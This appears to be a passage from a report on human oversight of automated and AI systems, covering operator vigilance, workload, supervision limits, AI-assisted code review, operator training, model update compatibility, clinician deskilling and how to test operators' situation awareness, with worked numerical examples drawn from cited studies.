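In *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), Mica Endsley, an engineer who has long studied situation awareness, argues that Bainbridge's warnings still hold and that AI calls for new ones because it takes over cognitive tasks. Two of her five ironies are that an AI system is hard to understand well enough to adapt to it, and that its limitations are opaque.

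An operator's workload depends partly on where the AI makes errors and whether the operator knows this. Suppose that sonar software marks 300 objects on the seabed, 30 of them on gravel, and makes errors only over gravel. If each object takes a minute to check, an operator who knows about the gravel can check those 30 in half an hour. An operator who doesn't know where the software fails must spend five hours checking all 300 or accept some unchecked.

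### Watching for rare errors

The better a system works, the less often its operator sees it fail, and people are poor at watching for rare events. Bainbridge, citing Mackworth's 1950 experiments, writes that even a highly motivated person cannot watch something effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, but then someone has to notice when an alarm has stopped working. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

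An alarm can detect high pressure, but usually no alarm sounds when a target-recognition aid mistakes a bus for a tank, because a system that could detect the mistake could also have corrected or at least flagged it. The operator therefore has to catch these mistakes.

If the operator catches a smaller share of errors as they become rarer, improving the model helps less than the gain in accuracy suggests. Suppose an aid gets 5% of its labels wrong and the operator catches 80% of the errors. Out of 10,000 labels, 500 are wrong and she misses 100 of them. A new version gets only 1% wrong, but because errors are now so rare, she catches just 20% of them. She misses 80 of the 100 wrong labels, so the number of missed errors falls by only a fifth even though the aid's errors fell by four-fifths.

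The half-hour limit comes from tasks in which people watch and wait. It may not apply to a radiologist reading one scan after another or a programmer reading code, because both are active throughout. They can still miss rare errors, but more from fatigue, haste or trust in the machine than from having nothing to do.

The largest body of evidence on supervising a machine that mostly works comes from cars. A partially automated car controls steering and speed, but its driver must stay alert and be ready to take over. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies, with 1,482 participants, that compared partially automated driving with manual driving. It found no significant difference in mental workload, but drivers were more likely to look away from the road and to do other things, such as using a phone,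 when the automation was on.

Drivers may have filled the time they gained with other activities, which would keep their total workload about the same. The studies behind the average also disagree. Some found that automation lowered workload, while one found that it raised workload and attributed the increase to the demands of supervising the car for a long time. The studies used different measures of workload, including questionnaires, heart rate and brain activity, which often give conflicting results. The result is therefore weak evidence that workload stays the same, but better evidence that drivers who have nothing to do don't simply watch the road more carefully.

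Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake for designers to try to hold an operator's attention by making the system appear to fail more often, because the operator would then stop trusting it.

### Responsibility for a machine's task

An old approach to function allocation assigns each task to the human or the machine, whichever does it better. Bainbridge and several writers she cites considered this insufficient because it does not address how the tasks fit together or how the person will stay able to do their own tasks. It also does not specify who has the authority to change a result or who is responsible for it.

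Suppose an intelligence unit uses an AI aid to identify vehicles but holds an operator responsible for every label she passes on. The aid produces 600 labels an hour, and she needs 20 seconds to check each one. Checking an hour's labels would take her 3 hours and 20 minutes, so she can check at most 180 an hour and has to pass on the other 420 unchecked. If one of those leads to an attack on a friendly vehicle, she will be on record as having approved it.

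The unit gave the task to the machine but left the operator responsible for it, without the authority to slow the machine down. The unit could let her set the pace or assign three more people to share the checking. If it needs all 600 labels and has no one to spare, the commander who chose that pace should be held responsible for the labels that nobody checked. After the second Patriot shootdown, by contrast, the Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director.

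Bainbridge considered such a job one of the worst types because it is very boring but carries great responsibility, and gives operators no chance to acquire or keep the abilities it requires. Operators sometimes change the allocation of work themselves. At one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present during the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

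### More automation and worse failures

Allocating more functions to automation tends to improve performance and reduce workload while the automation works, but to make performance worse when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls farther. The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues later defended its findings in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" stands for degree of automation). Three of the four had worked on the meta-analysis.

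The degree of automation rises when a machine takes on later stages of a task or does more within a stage. In a hospital, software might draw attention to abnormal symptoms, then combine them into a diagnosis, then recommend a treatment, and finally give the treatment through an infusion pump. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by outcome, then measured how closely the two rankings agreed, from −1 (exactly opposite) to +1 (identical).

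| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that operators reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Automation improves routine performance much more clearly than it reduces workload. Only six of the 12 experiments found that operators reported less workload with more automation. Four found no relationship, and two found a strong increase.

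The trade-off was sharpest when automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. In six experiments that compared these two types of system, the correlation was +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a breakdown. The second figure is uncertain because only two of the six experiments seem to have measured performance after a breakdown. Still, it is plausible that operators know less about a situation when they no longer choose the action. For example, a physician who receives a diagnosis and chooses the treatment herself has to think about the patient's condition, while one who approves a recommended treatment can do so without much thought and knows less if the software then goes down.

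These correlations show how consistently the results pointed in one direction, not how large the effects were. Most participants were students. In the breakdown experiments, the automation stopped completely and the operator had to do the task by hand. An AI aid more often keeps running and gives an occasional wrong answer, so its operator may not realize she should take over. The experiments may therefore understate how hard it is for operators to handle an AI aid's errors.

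In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the lumberjack effect with expert operators doing realistic control tasks in a full-scope simulator. They concluded that the trade-off did not appear there and that earlier evidence for it in complex work was weak. Responding to another critic, they argued that complex systems are fundamentally different from simple ones and essentially unpredictable, so researchers should develop design principles from observation instead of deducing performance from laboratory data. Wickens and colleagues replied that features of the simulation, its measures and its results limited what the study could show.

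Given this disagreement, it is unclear whether trained crews suffer as much as students do when automation fails. Their procedures, colleagues and other instruments may help them keep track of the situation, but one simulator study is not enough evidence to assume so. A buyer has to test this by making the system fail in a trial with its own crews.

### How many machines can one person supervise?

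Armed forces hope to have one person supervise several uncrewed vehicles, and a simple formula gives an upper limit. Suppose that an operator looks after several drones that each need her regularly. Let *IT* (interaction time) be the time she spends on one drone at each visit, and *NT* (neglect time) the time it can then run acceptably on its own. While the first drone runs alone, she can visit *NT*/*IT* others before it needs her again. Counting the first drone as well, the number she can supervise is

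*N* = *NT*/*IT* + 1

rounded down to a whole number.

If a drone can run for 8 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention, *N* is 8/2 + 1 = 5, because five 2-minute visits exactly fill each drone's 10-minute cycle. If the operator needs another minute at the start of each visit to recall what the drone is doing and see what has changed, *IT* rises to 3 minutes and *N* falls to 8/3 + 1 ≈ 3.7, or three whole drones. With a fourth drone, the visits would take 12 minutes but the cycle is only 11, so every drone would wait a minute too long. A display that saved the operator the extra minute would let her handle five drones instead of three.

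With five drones, the operator is busy every minute of the shift and has no time to report to her commander or think ahead. If she needs 30% of her time for tasks like these, she can supervise only three drones, even without the extra minute.

A pilot who directs uncrewed aircraft from her own cockpit has even less time. If flying her own aircraft takes 60% of her time, she has 4 minutes in every 10 for the others, enough for two aircraft at 2 minutes each. If each needs 3 minutes, she can manage only one. This assumes she can divide her time neatly, but her own aircraft may need all her attention just when one of the others needs her too. Testers also lack standard measures for such arrangements. According to Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025), nobody had yet developed a pilot rating scale specifically for testing aircraft with AI. The existing scales assume that a human pilot's skill and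 alertness contribute to the performance being rated.

The formula also leaves out simultaneous failures. Suppose that each of five drones has a 5% chance of failing in any 10-minute cycle. If they fail independently, two or more will fail in the same cycle about once in 44 cycles, and all five about once in 3 million. But if all five run the same model and fly into the same fog, they may fail together, in the worst case once in 20 cycles. Even if the operator needs only 2 minutes to deal with each failure, the last drone waits 8 minutes.

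With an opaque system, the operator may not know *NT*. Suppose *NT* averages 8 minutes in trials, but the drone goes off course after 2 minutes in half of them and after 14 in the other half. An operator who plans for the average will return half the time to a drone that has been off course for 6 minutes. If she plans for the worse case, *N* is 2/2 + 1 = 2. She could allow each drone more time if she knew which conditions caused the early failures, or if the drone reliably alerted her when it was in trouble, but a model that fails without any sign of uncertainty gives her neither the explanation nor the alert.

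An operator can supervise more robots in a swarm because she gives instructions to groups rather than to individual robots. If she directs five groups of 20 robots, and each group needs 2 minutes of her attention in every 10, she can in principle supervise 100 robots with the effort of supervising five. But she may then learn little about any one robot, and someone has to deal with those that break down.

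*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) gives one team's account of five large field experiments in OFFSET, a swarm program run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. The team used a mixed swarm of cheap ground and air vehicles and divided its people into five roles. A swarm commander planned the mission and changed the plan as it progressed, without commanding the robots directly. A swarm operator turned the plan into tactics in the control software, kept track of the situation and reported to the commander. The other three roles were swarm health engineer, field operations officer and field support personnel, so counting only the operator would greatly underestimate how many people a swarm needs.

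### When developers doubled their output

A programmer who supervises AI agents can apply the same formula. If an agent works for 30 minutes and its code takes her 15 minutes to review, she can keep up with three agents. If she approves the code after a 3-minute glance, she can keep up with 11. The formula gives the number of agents she can attend to, and she can raise it by spending less time on each. Her agents can at least wait safely, since unreviewed code does no harm until someone merges it into the product.

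*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can review before it becomes part of the product. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

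Output doubled, from an average of 21.2 pull requests per active developer per month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, but only part of the increase came from AI. By comparing each developer with colleagues in the same month, the researchers estimated that AI use had multiplied a developer's output by about 1.46. They stressed that the exact size of the effect was uncertain because developers chose when and how much to use AI. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so smaller requests do not explain the higher count.

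Between early 2025 and April 2026, the company's number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in the same length of time in April 2026. The number that people reviewed rose from 89 to about 211, and the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

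The remaining human review also became less thorough. The share of pull requests that reviewers commented on fell from 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many without comment.

Quality did not fall sharply, as far as the researchers could tell. Reversals of earlier changes became a slightly smaller share of all pull requests. In the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. The company may previously have reviewed more code than it needed to, or the AI reviewers may have caught enough of the errors. But He and colleagues point out that these measures miss undiscovered defects, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain. Some faults may also take longer to find when fewer people read the code.

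Workload depends not only on the number of pull requests per reviewer but also on how long each review takes and how much time the reviewer has. An approval without comments doesn't show how carefully the reviewer read the code. Other signs suggest that developers were somewhat busier. They were active on 15.2 days a month instead of 14.1, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. Part of that increase may only reflect the larger number of pull requests, since each one leaves a time stamp. The company placed no limit on AI spending and had many new repositories, where AI helped most, so other firms may see smaller gains in output.

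Most reviewers surveyed for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reported a larger volume of pull requests and said that low-effort, AI-written submissions from newcomers added to it. Using AI to review code may not reduce their workload. Developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said that AI review helped with quality and speed, but those who used it did not report less difficulty keeping up. AI review may save little effort, or the developers with the most to review may be the ones who adopt it.

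Public projects show a weaker shift. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human held steady at about 80% for those without signs of AI authorship, and was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with such signs. The gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among contributors the paper calls fleet operators, the share fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents were in use.

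Some companies have gone further and removed people from code review. *Level Up!* quotes the software company StrongDM, whose instructions to its AI agents forbid human review of code. Under such a rule, a firm cannot blame a reviewer who had no time to read the code, but it still has to decide who is responsible for faults. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can skip human review, set targets for how much people review and how thoroughly, and track the code that nobody reads any more.

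## How should operators be trained?

Before starting work, an operator who can check only some of a system's outputs needs to learn how to choose which ones to check. With older equipment, instructors could begin with the mechanism. Hawley writes that to intervene well, operators of automated systems often need deep knowledge of them, including how the control algorithms determine what the system does. Nobody can give an operator that kind of knowledge of a large learned model, but if testers have documented how the model behaves, an instructor can teach her that.

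### What instructors can teach about an opaque system

The operator of a target-recognition aid has to learn where it fails, for example on vehicles under camouflage nets. She also has to learn what its outputs mean. If the aid shows "tank, 90%", she should know whether labels marked 90% are right nine times in ten. She should also know that the aid always assigns some category, even to a combine harvester. To decide when to verify a label, she has to consider how much harm a mistake could do as well as how likely it is, so she might check every "hostile" label near a town but only one in ten over empty desert. She must also be able to take over, which means identifying vehicles from the raw images herself and knowing how to stop the aid's labels from reaching anyone else in the meantime.

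An operator can learn what the outputs mean in a classroom, but she needs practice with the particular aid to learn which labels to doubt. General courses in AI literacy don't provide that practice. They explain how machine learning works and warn that models can be biased or confidently wrong, which applies to every system and remains useful after updates. But a warning that AI makes mistakes may only make her more sceptical in general, which lowers accuracy if she cannot tell right labels from wrong ones. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people with a middling background in AI switched to its advice more often than novices or experts did. The survey involved no training, so it cannot show that a short course would have the same effect, but the result is a reason to test such courses before relying on them.

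Professional bodies have begun to offer something between the two. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) cites a European curriculum for using AI safely in endoscopy, which covers both doctors' reluctance to follow an algorithm and the risks of using one. Such a curriculum can use examples from trainees' own work, but they still have to learn how their hospital's product behaves.

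Trainees learn little about rare failures from ordinary practice. If an aid errs once in 200 outputs, a trainee who works through 100 typical cases has a 61% chance of seeing no errors (0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61). The instructor therefore has to collect the aid's known errors and show trainees more of them than they would meet at work. But a trainee who sees 20 errors in 100 practice cases may expect the aid to be right only 80% of the time, and then override it too often at work. The instructor also needs to tell trainees the true error rate and, ideally, have them practise on a second set of cases with errors at that rate.

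### Practising with failures

Seeing a system fail affects operators more than being warned that it can. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), 24 people ran a simulated process plant while doing several other tasks. An automated aid raised an alarm when something went wrong and diagnosed the fault. During training, some participants saw the aid miss faults, while the others only received a warning that it might fail.

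Participants who had experienced misses were less complacent about the alarms afterwards and made fewer omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the aid has raised no alarm. But they were no less complacent about the aid's diagnoses and made as many commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation. They seem to have learned to distrust the function that had failed rather than the aid as a whole.

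With only 24 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on commission errors. The pattern is still plausible, because the two errors call for different habits. An operator has to keep watching the plant when the aid gives no alarm in order to catch a missed one, and has to check the aid's diagnosis against the instruments before acting on it in order to catch a wrong one. Practising one habit gives little practice in the other, so an instructor who wants to teach both has to stage both kinds of failure.

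The wider literature gives little reason to expect training to solve the problem. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, practice alone does not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, which affects experts as well as novices. However, Bahner's participants made fewer omission errors, so training can reduce errors even if it cannot prevent them entirely.

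Newer results are mixed. In the Australian experiment of 2025, feedback meant to calibrate people's trust did not make them more accurate. However, physicians trained in AI seem to benefit more from language models. They may have learned to spot the model's errors, or they may only use a good model more. Researchers testing a training program can distinguish these two effects only if they separately report how often people catch the model's errors, as in a good test of explanations.

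The order of the practice cases may matter too. In Dratsch's study, radiologists first saw ten correct suggestions from the AI, and many then followed its wrong ones. A vendor's demonstration on cases the system handles well could have the same effect on a new crew. An instructor can avoid this by including an AI failure in the first session.

### When a better model makes the team worse

An update to an AI system can make good training obsolete. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues studied this in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), using a simulated assembly line where workers learned when to trust an AI named Marvin. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), a shorter version of the work, describes the experiment.

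Marvin was right 80% of the time for the first 75 of the 150 rounds. The researchers then replaced it with a version that was right 85% of the time. For one group, the new version made no new errors. If the old version had failed on all blue squares, for example, the new one might fail only on small blue squares. For another group, the new version failed on some objects that the old one had got right.

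Workers whose update introduced new errors earned less than workers who kept the old, less accurate version of Marvin, because they had to relearn when to trust Marvin. Workers whose update introduced no new errors earned more.

An outdated mental model can be costly. The payoffs are again 4 cents for accepting a right recommendation and a loss of 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. Suppose a worker has learned exactly where the old Marvin fails. In 100 rounds she accepts 80 right recommendations, computes the other 20 answers for no pay and earns $3.20. Now suppose that all 15 of the new version's errors are on objects she has learned to trust. Until she notices, she accepts 65 right recommendations and 15 wrong ones, which earns her $2.60 − $2.40 = $0.20. Once she has learned the new pattern, she can earn $3.40. Compared with the old version, she loses an average of 3 cents per round before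 relearning and gains only 0.2 cents per round afterwards, so she needs 15 rounds after relearning to make up for each round before it. A smaller penalty for mistakes would shrink the loss, but she would still earn less at first than she did with the old version.

Bansal and colleagues also retrained models on real data to predict whether offenders would reoffend, hospital patients would die and borrowers would default. They gave each update a compatibility score, the share of the old model's correct answers that the new one also got right. The new models all performed better overall, but their compatibility scores ranged from 40% to 76%. The old models had learned from only 200 examples and the new ones from 5,000, so an update to a mature product would probably change less.

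These new errors arise because standard training takes no account of what the previous version got right. Bansal and colleagues changed this by adding a second penalty:

*L*′ = *L* + *λD*

Here *L* is the usual penalty for errors, *D* is an extra penalty for errors on cases the old model got right, and *λ* is the weight the developer gives to *D*. Raising *λ* at first improved compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but further improvements reduced accuracy more. A follow-up, *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020), adapted the method to individual users, with gains that varied widely between groups. Personal versions would be awkward for a crew, because operators who take over from one another would each have to know a different set of errors.

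### Change notices and retraining

A developer who does not constrain an update can at least tell operators what has changed. Suppose the old version of a target-recognition aid labels 920 of 1,000 archived images correctly and the new version labels 950 correctly. If the new version corrects 60 of the old version's 80 errors, it must also mislabel 30 images that the old version labeled correctly. Operators most need to know about these new errors, but a notice that accuracy has risen from 92% to 95% would omit them. The new version's compatibility score, the share of the old version's correct labels that it keeps, is 890/920, or about 97%.

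The next step is to check whether the 30 images have anything in common. If 24 of them show trucks with trailers, the notice can include a warning that the aid now often mislabels trucks with trailers, and an instructor can build an hour's practice around them. If the images have nothing in common that a person could see, operators can't learn from a notice which labels to doubt. The buyer can then ask for a more compatible version, keep the old one, or have operators check more labels until a new pattern becomes clear.

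Whether a crew needs retraining after an update depends on where the new errors are. Bansal and colleagues call an update locally compatible if the new version is still right in every case where the old one was right and the user trusted it. New errors are much more dangerous on vehicles that operators have learned to pass without checking than on vehicles they check anyway. A unit could therefore require retraining whenever testers find new errors on vehicles that operators pass unchecked, even if overall accuracy has improved. To do this, the unit has to know which labels its operators check in practice, and these may differ from the ones required by the manual.

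Operators may also need retraining when the procedures around a system change but the software does not. Before the second Patriot shootdown, commanders had begun keeping launchers on standby, which turned an order to make them ready into an order to fire. *Machine Failing* quotes a similar concern from the US Navy's review of the USS John McCain collision, that designers tend to add automation without considering its effect on operators trained on older equipment. Skilled users of the old version may be the most at risk, because they have more habits to unlearn than newcomers.

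### Losing the skill to work without AI

Operators can also lose skills they had before they started using the AI. This matters most when the AI stops working, but it can also matter while the AI is running, because operators use the same skills to catch its errors.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen. The centres then used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and in the three months after.

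The share of these colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% CI 1.6 to 10.5 points). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience. The difference remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI, so something else that changed that winter could explain the drop. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take patients from the waiting list. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI. These patients may have differed from earlier ones in ways the researchers did not record. The doctors may also have hurried, but the study had no data on how long they spent looking.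 Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high figures to be followed by more ordinary ones, could partly explain the larger falls at the centres with the highest rates.

The colonoscopies done with AI give another reason for caution. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, also below the 28.4% they had found without AI before it was introduced. AI may have eroded their skill by more than its help made up for. But detection rates with and without AI would both have fallen if the later patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors had less time. Budzyń and colleagues also note that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI because doctors in the comparison groups were performing below their usual standard.

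If the AI did cause the drop, it may have done so by making the doctors less motivated and less focused when it was off, as Budzyń and colleagues suggest. The doctors had probably not forgotten how to recognise adenomas, because they had decades of experience, the period was short, and they still did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI. If motivation and focus were the problem, regular practice without AI, the usual remedy for fading skills, may not be enough, because these doctors were already getting it. Showing them their own detection rates without AI might help more, although nobody has tested this.

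Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting loss in a prospective trial at three Norwegian clinics. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before using an AI, while using it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
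| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The improvement with AI was statistically significant only for the inexperienced doctors. After adjustment for differences between patients, these doctors performed about as well after the AI was removed as they had before it was introduced, so they had neither lost skill nor learned much from using it.

Both studies may be right, because they measured different things. The Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI, but this would not help a hospital that plans to keep it.

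The Norwegian trial also does not rule out a real loss of skill. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors is compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors gained more than a year of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Added practice could also have hidden a loss in a three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called this result reassuring, but Pedersen and colleagues note that doctors may naturally improve over such a long period.

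These studies justify monitoring more than alarm. A hospital can track each doctor's results on days when the AI is off, and it should start tracking results before it installs the AI so that it has a baseline.

### Expertise and drill

Hawley argues that crews need deep expertise, but that the Army trained Patriot crews in procedures instead. Before 2003, training aimed mainly to certify crews to join their unit's rotation. Instructors judged them by whether they carried out set procedures correctly, and the Army's own board of inquiry later criticised this emphasis on "rote drills" over critical thinking. Hawley calls such crews brittle, like the software, because neither can cope with a situation it was not prepared for.

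Hawley blames a common belief that more automation requires less expertise. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army used less experienced Patriot crews and gave them less training. He writes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, because the crew has no good basis for overruling it.

His alternative is a long period of hands-on practice with "tough cases" that stretch trainees' skill and their understanding of the system. For example, an instructor might show a Patriot crew three tracks that all meet the criteria for an anti-radiation missile and do not answer the identification query. One is a missile, another is a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder, and the third is caused by radar interference. They look the same on the display at first, so a memorised response would be wrong for two of the three. The crew has to work out what further information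 would tell them apart, such as whether a neighbouring battery sees the same track or whether a friendly flight is due. The instructor can then grade the crew's questions as well as its decision.

After the shootdowns, the Army added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught crews how to query the system to check its classifications. But according to Hawley, it did not make the training much longer, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became proficient. Those moves result from the Army's personnel policy, so better courses cannot prevent them.

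Hawley draws on decades of work with Patriot crews and on general research into expertise, but he does not compare crews trained in these two ways. Drill is also useful, because a crew with one minute to act cannot reason from first principles, and a memorised procedure works well when a fault is familiar and easy to recognise. The 737 MAX pilots had such a procedure, but training on tough cases would have given them practice in working out that it applied when several warnings were competing for their attention.

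Expertise may not be enough either. Hawley admits that he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for people who supervise a nearly autonomous system, given how poorly people keep watch for rare events. With learned models, the tough cases used in training also go out of date. Developers may fix the failures taught in this year's course and introduce others that nobody has found yet.

### Handlers of opaque systems

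Wood proposes that people who work with opaque AI think of themselves as handlers, like soldiers who work with combat dogs, rather than as users of a tool. A handler cannot see into the dog's mind, but she knows from long experience what it will do and senses when it is likely to misbehave. Wood argues that we trust friends and colleagues in the same way, without being able to inspect how they reach their decisions. He thinks an opaque system could also earn trust by passing tests in a great many conditions.

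Handlers should therefore start training before the system is finished. Wood wants them to be present while developers train the model, to see what data it learns from and which mistakes it makes, and to try to trick or break it. After a mission, they should help technicians find out what went wrong, and they should have a say in how the model is retrained. He thinks a unit cannot buy a trained AI and expect to use it well, just as it cannot buy a trained dog and expect it to obey a stranger.

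Trying to break the system is good advice even if one rejects the comparison with dogs, because it gives trainees the experience of failure that helped Bahner's participants. It also makes Wood's idea of familiarity partly testable, because a tester can ask a handler to predict where the system will fail and count how often she is right.

Wood's claim about trust needs a qualification. People can trust something they don't understand, but whether they should depends on how well they can predict it, and familiarity may make them overconfident in their predictions. Wood concedes in a footnote that pet owners do not always predict their animals' behaviour as well as people with more technical knowledge, and that familiarity must be combined with some technical knowledge. Handlers also need feedback to develop sound intuition. A dog's handler can see when it ignores a command, but the operator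 of a target-recognition aid may never learn which labels were wrong.

The analogy is weakest when the software changes. A dog changes little from day to day, and its handler can watch as new training gradually changes it, but a model can be replaced overnight by a version that looks identical and fails on different things. Wood proposes that handlers take part in retraining. That may be possible for a system that an armed force develops itself, but a hospital or software firm that rents a language model from a vendor usually has no such access. Even a handler who was present could not watch a model learn from millions of examples as she would watch a dog learn to search a building. She could usefully study a list of the cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong.

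AI systems also differ from dogs in that copies of a model share the same faults, whereas two dogs of the same breed have separate histories and make their own mistakes. Wood acknowledges that a failure can spread across a network of AI systems and concludes that their handlers must keep closer control of them than dog handlers do. But close control by each handler would not reveal a rare fault quickly. Suppose a fault appears once in 10,000 outputs and each handler sees 200 outputs a week. A handler who relies on her own experience will take about 50 weeks to see it. A hundred handlers of identical copies will together see it about twice a week, but each may take it for an isolated mistake unless they record their errors in one place. Anything one handler learns about a model is true of every copy until the next update, whereas a dog handler's knowledge is mostly useful with her own dog.

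Wood also wants handlers to be responsible for what their systems do, as dog handlers are for their dogs. This would settle who answers for a mistake, but it is fair only if handlers can refuse to use a system they no longer know. A dog handler whose animal came back from the kennels behaving strangely would keep it on the leash until she understood the change. An AI handler would likewise need the right to refuse a new version of her software, and to keep using the old one while she practises with the new.

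## What should a human-system integration test measure?

An operator's right to refuse a new version of the software is of little use if nobody can tell whether she knows that version well enough. Mission results alone don't show whether she does. Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023), in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, warn testers not to infer from good performance that an operator understood her situation, because awareness makes good decisions more likely but does not guarantee them. For example, an operator who doesn't know that her target-recognition aid fails on vehicles under camouflage nets can still perform well in a test without nets.

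A test has to measure what the operator understands, what she decides and what she does, because any one of these can go wrong when the others are right. She may know that the aid is unreliable in towns but pass on its label anyway because she is in a hurry, or she may rightly decide to recall a drone and then select the wrong one. Teaching her more about the AI would not prevent either mistake.

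### Behaviour, questionnaires and interviews

Suppose an operator accepts a wrong "hostile" label. The system's log shows that she accepted it after three seconds without opening the image, but not why. In a questionnaire after the mission, she reports that she felt rushed and thought poorly of the aid, which doesn't explain that decision. In an interview, she recalls answering a radio call at the time. People forget their reasons or make them sound better, especially once they know they made a mistake, so the tester checks the radio recording. If it confirms her account, having a colleague handle the radio would probably help more than further training on the aid's errors.

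Testers can combine evidence in this way only if they record which person, mission and moment each piece belongs to. Crew averages can mislead them by hiding operators who act against their own opinion of the aid. Suppose one operator rates her trust in the aid at 6 out of 7 but accepts only 20% of its labels without checking, while another rates her trust at 2 but accepts 80%. On average, the crew's trust is 4 and it accepts half of the labels unchecked, which looks like moderate trust and moderate reliance. Testers might learn from interviews that a standing order requires the first operator to check most labels, and that the second has more images than she can look at.

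### Can the operator predict the system?

The most direct way to test an operator's mental model is to ask her what the system will do next. A tester shows her an image that the aid has not yet labeled, asks which label it will give and whether that label will be right, and then compares her answers with the aid's label and the correct one. Poursabzi-Sangdeh's participants answered a question like the first when they guessed what price the model would predict for an apartment. Whether the output will be right matters more to an operator who has to decide which outputs to check.

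An operator can score well at predicting whether an accurate aid will be right without knowing anything about the aid. Suppose the aid labels 90 of 100 images correctly. An operator who expects every label to be right scores 90%. A colleague who foresees 8 of the 10 errors but also expects errors on 15 of the other 90 images scores only 83%, although she knows far more about where the aid fails. Scoring predictions separately for correct and wrong labels, then averaging the two scores, corrects this. The first operator gets 100% on the correct labels and 0% on the wrong ones, an average of 50%. Her colleague gets 83% and 80%, an average of about 82%.

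Testers can examine boundary awareness more simply by giving the operator a list of conditions, such as dusk, snow, nets and trailers, and asking where she expects the aid to have trouble. They then compare her answers with the aid's results in each condition. Counting her two kinds of mistake separately is useful because relying on the aid where it is weak may lead to deaths, while doubting it where it is strong mostly wastes time. Testers should also ask a few questions about what the outputs mean, such as what the display will show for a combine harvester.

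An operator may score low because the aid's errors are hard to predict. If the errors are scattered across ordinary-looking images, even testers who have all the results may be unable to say which clear-day image the aid will get wrong next. Testers can check for this by trying to predict the errors themselves from what the operator can see. If they do no better than she does, more training is unlikely to help.

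### Questions in the middle of a mission

A prediction test measures what the operator knows about the system in general. Situation awareness also depends on what she notices during a particular mission. Green and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses write that testers rarely measure situation awareness objectively in operational tests. They recommend asking the operator factual questions about the mission during the mission, at least when the system is meant to improve situation awareness.

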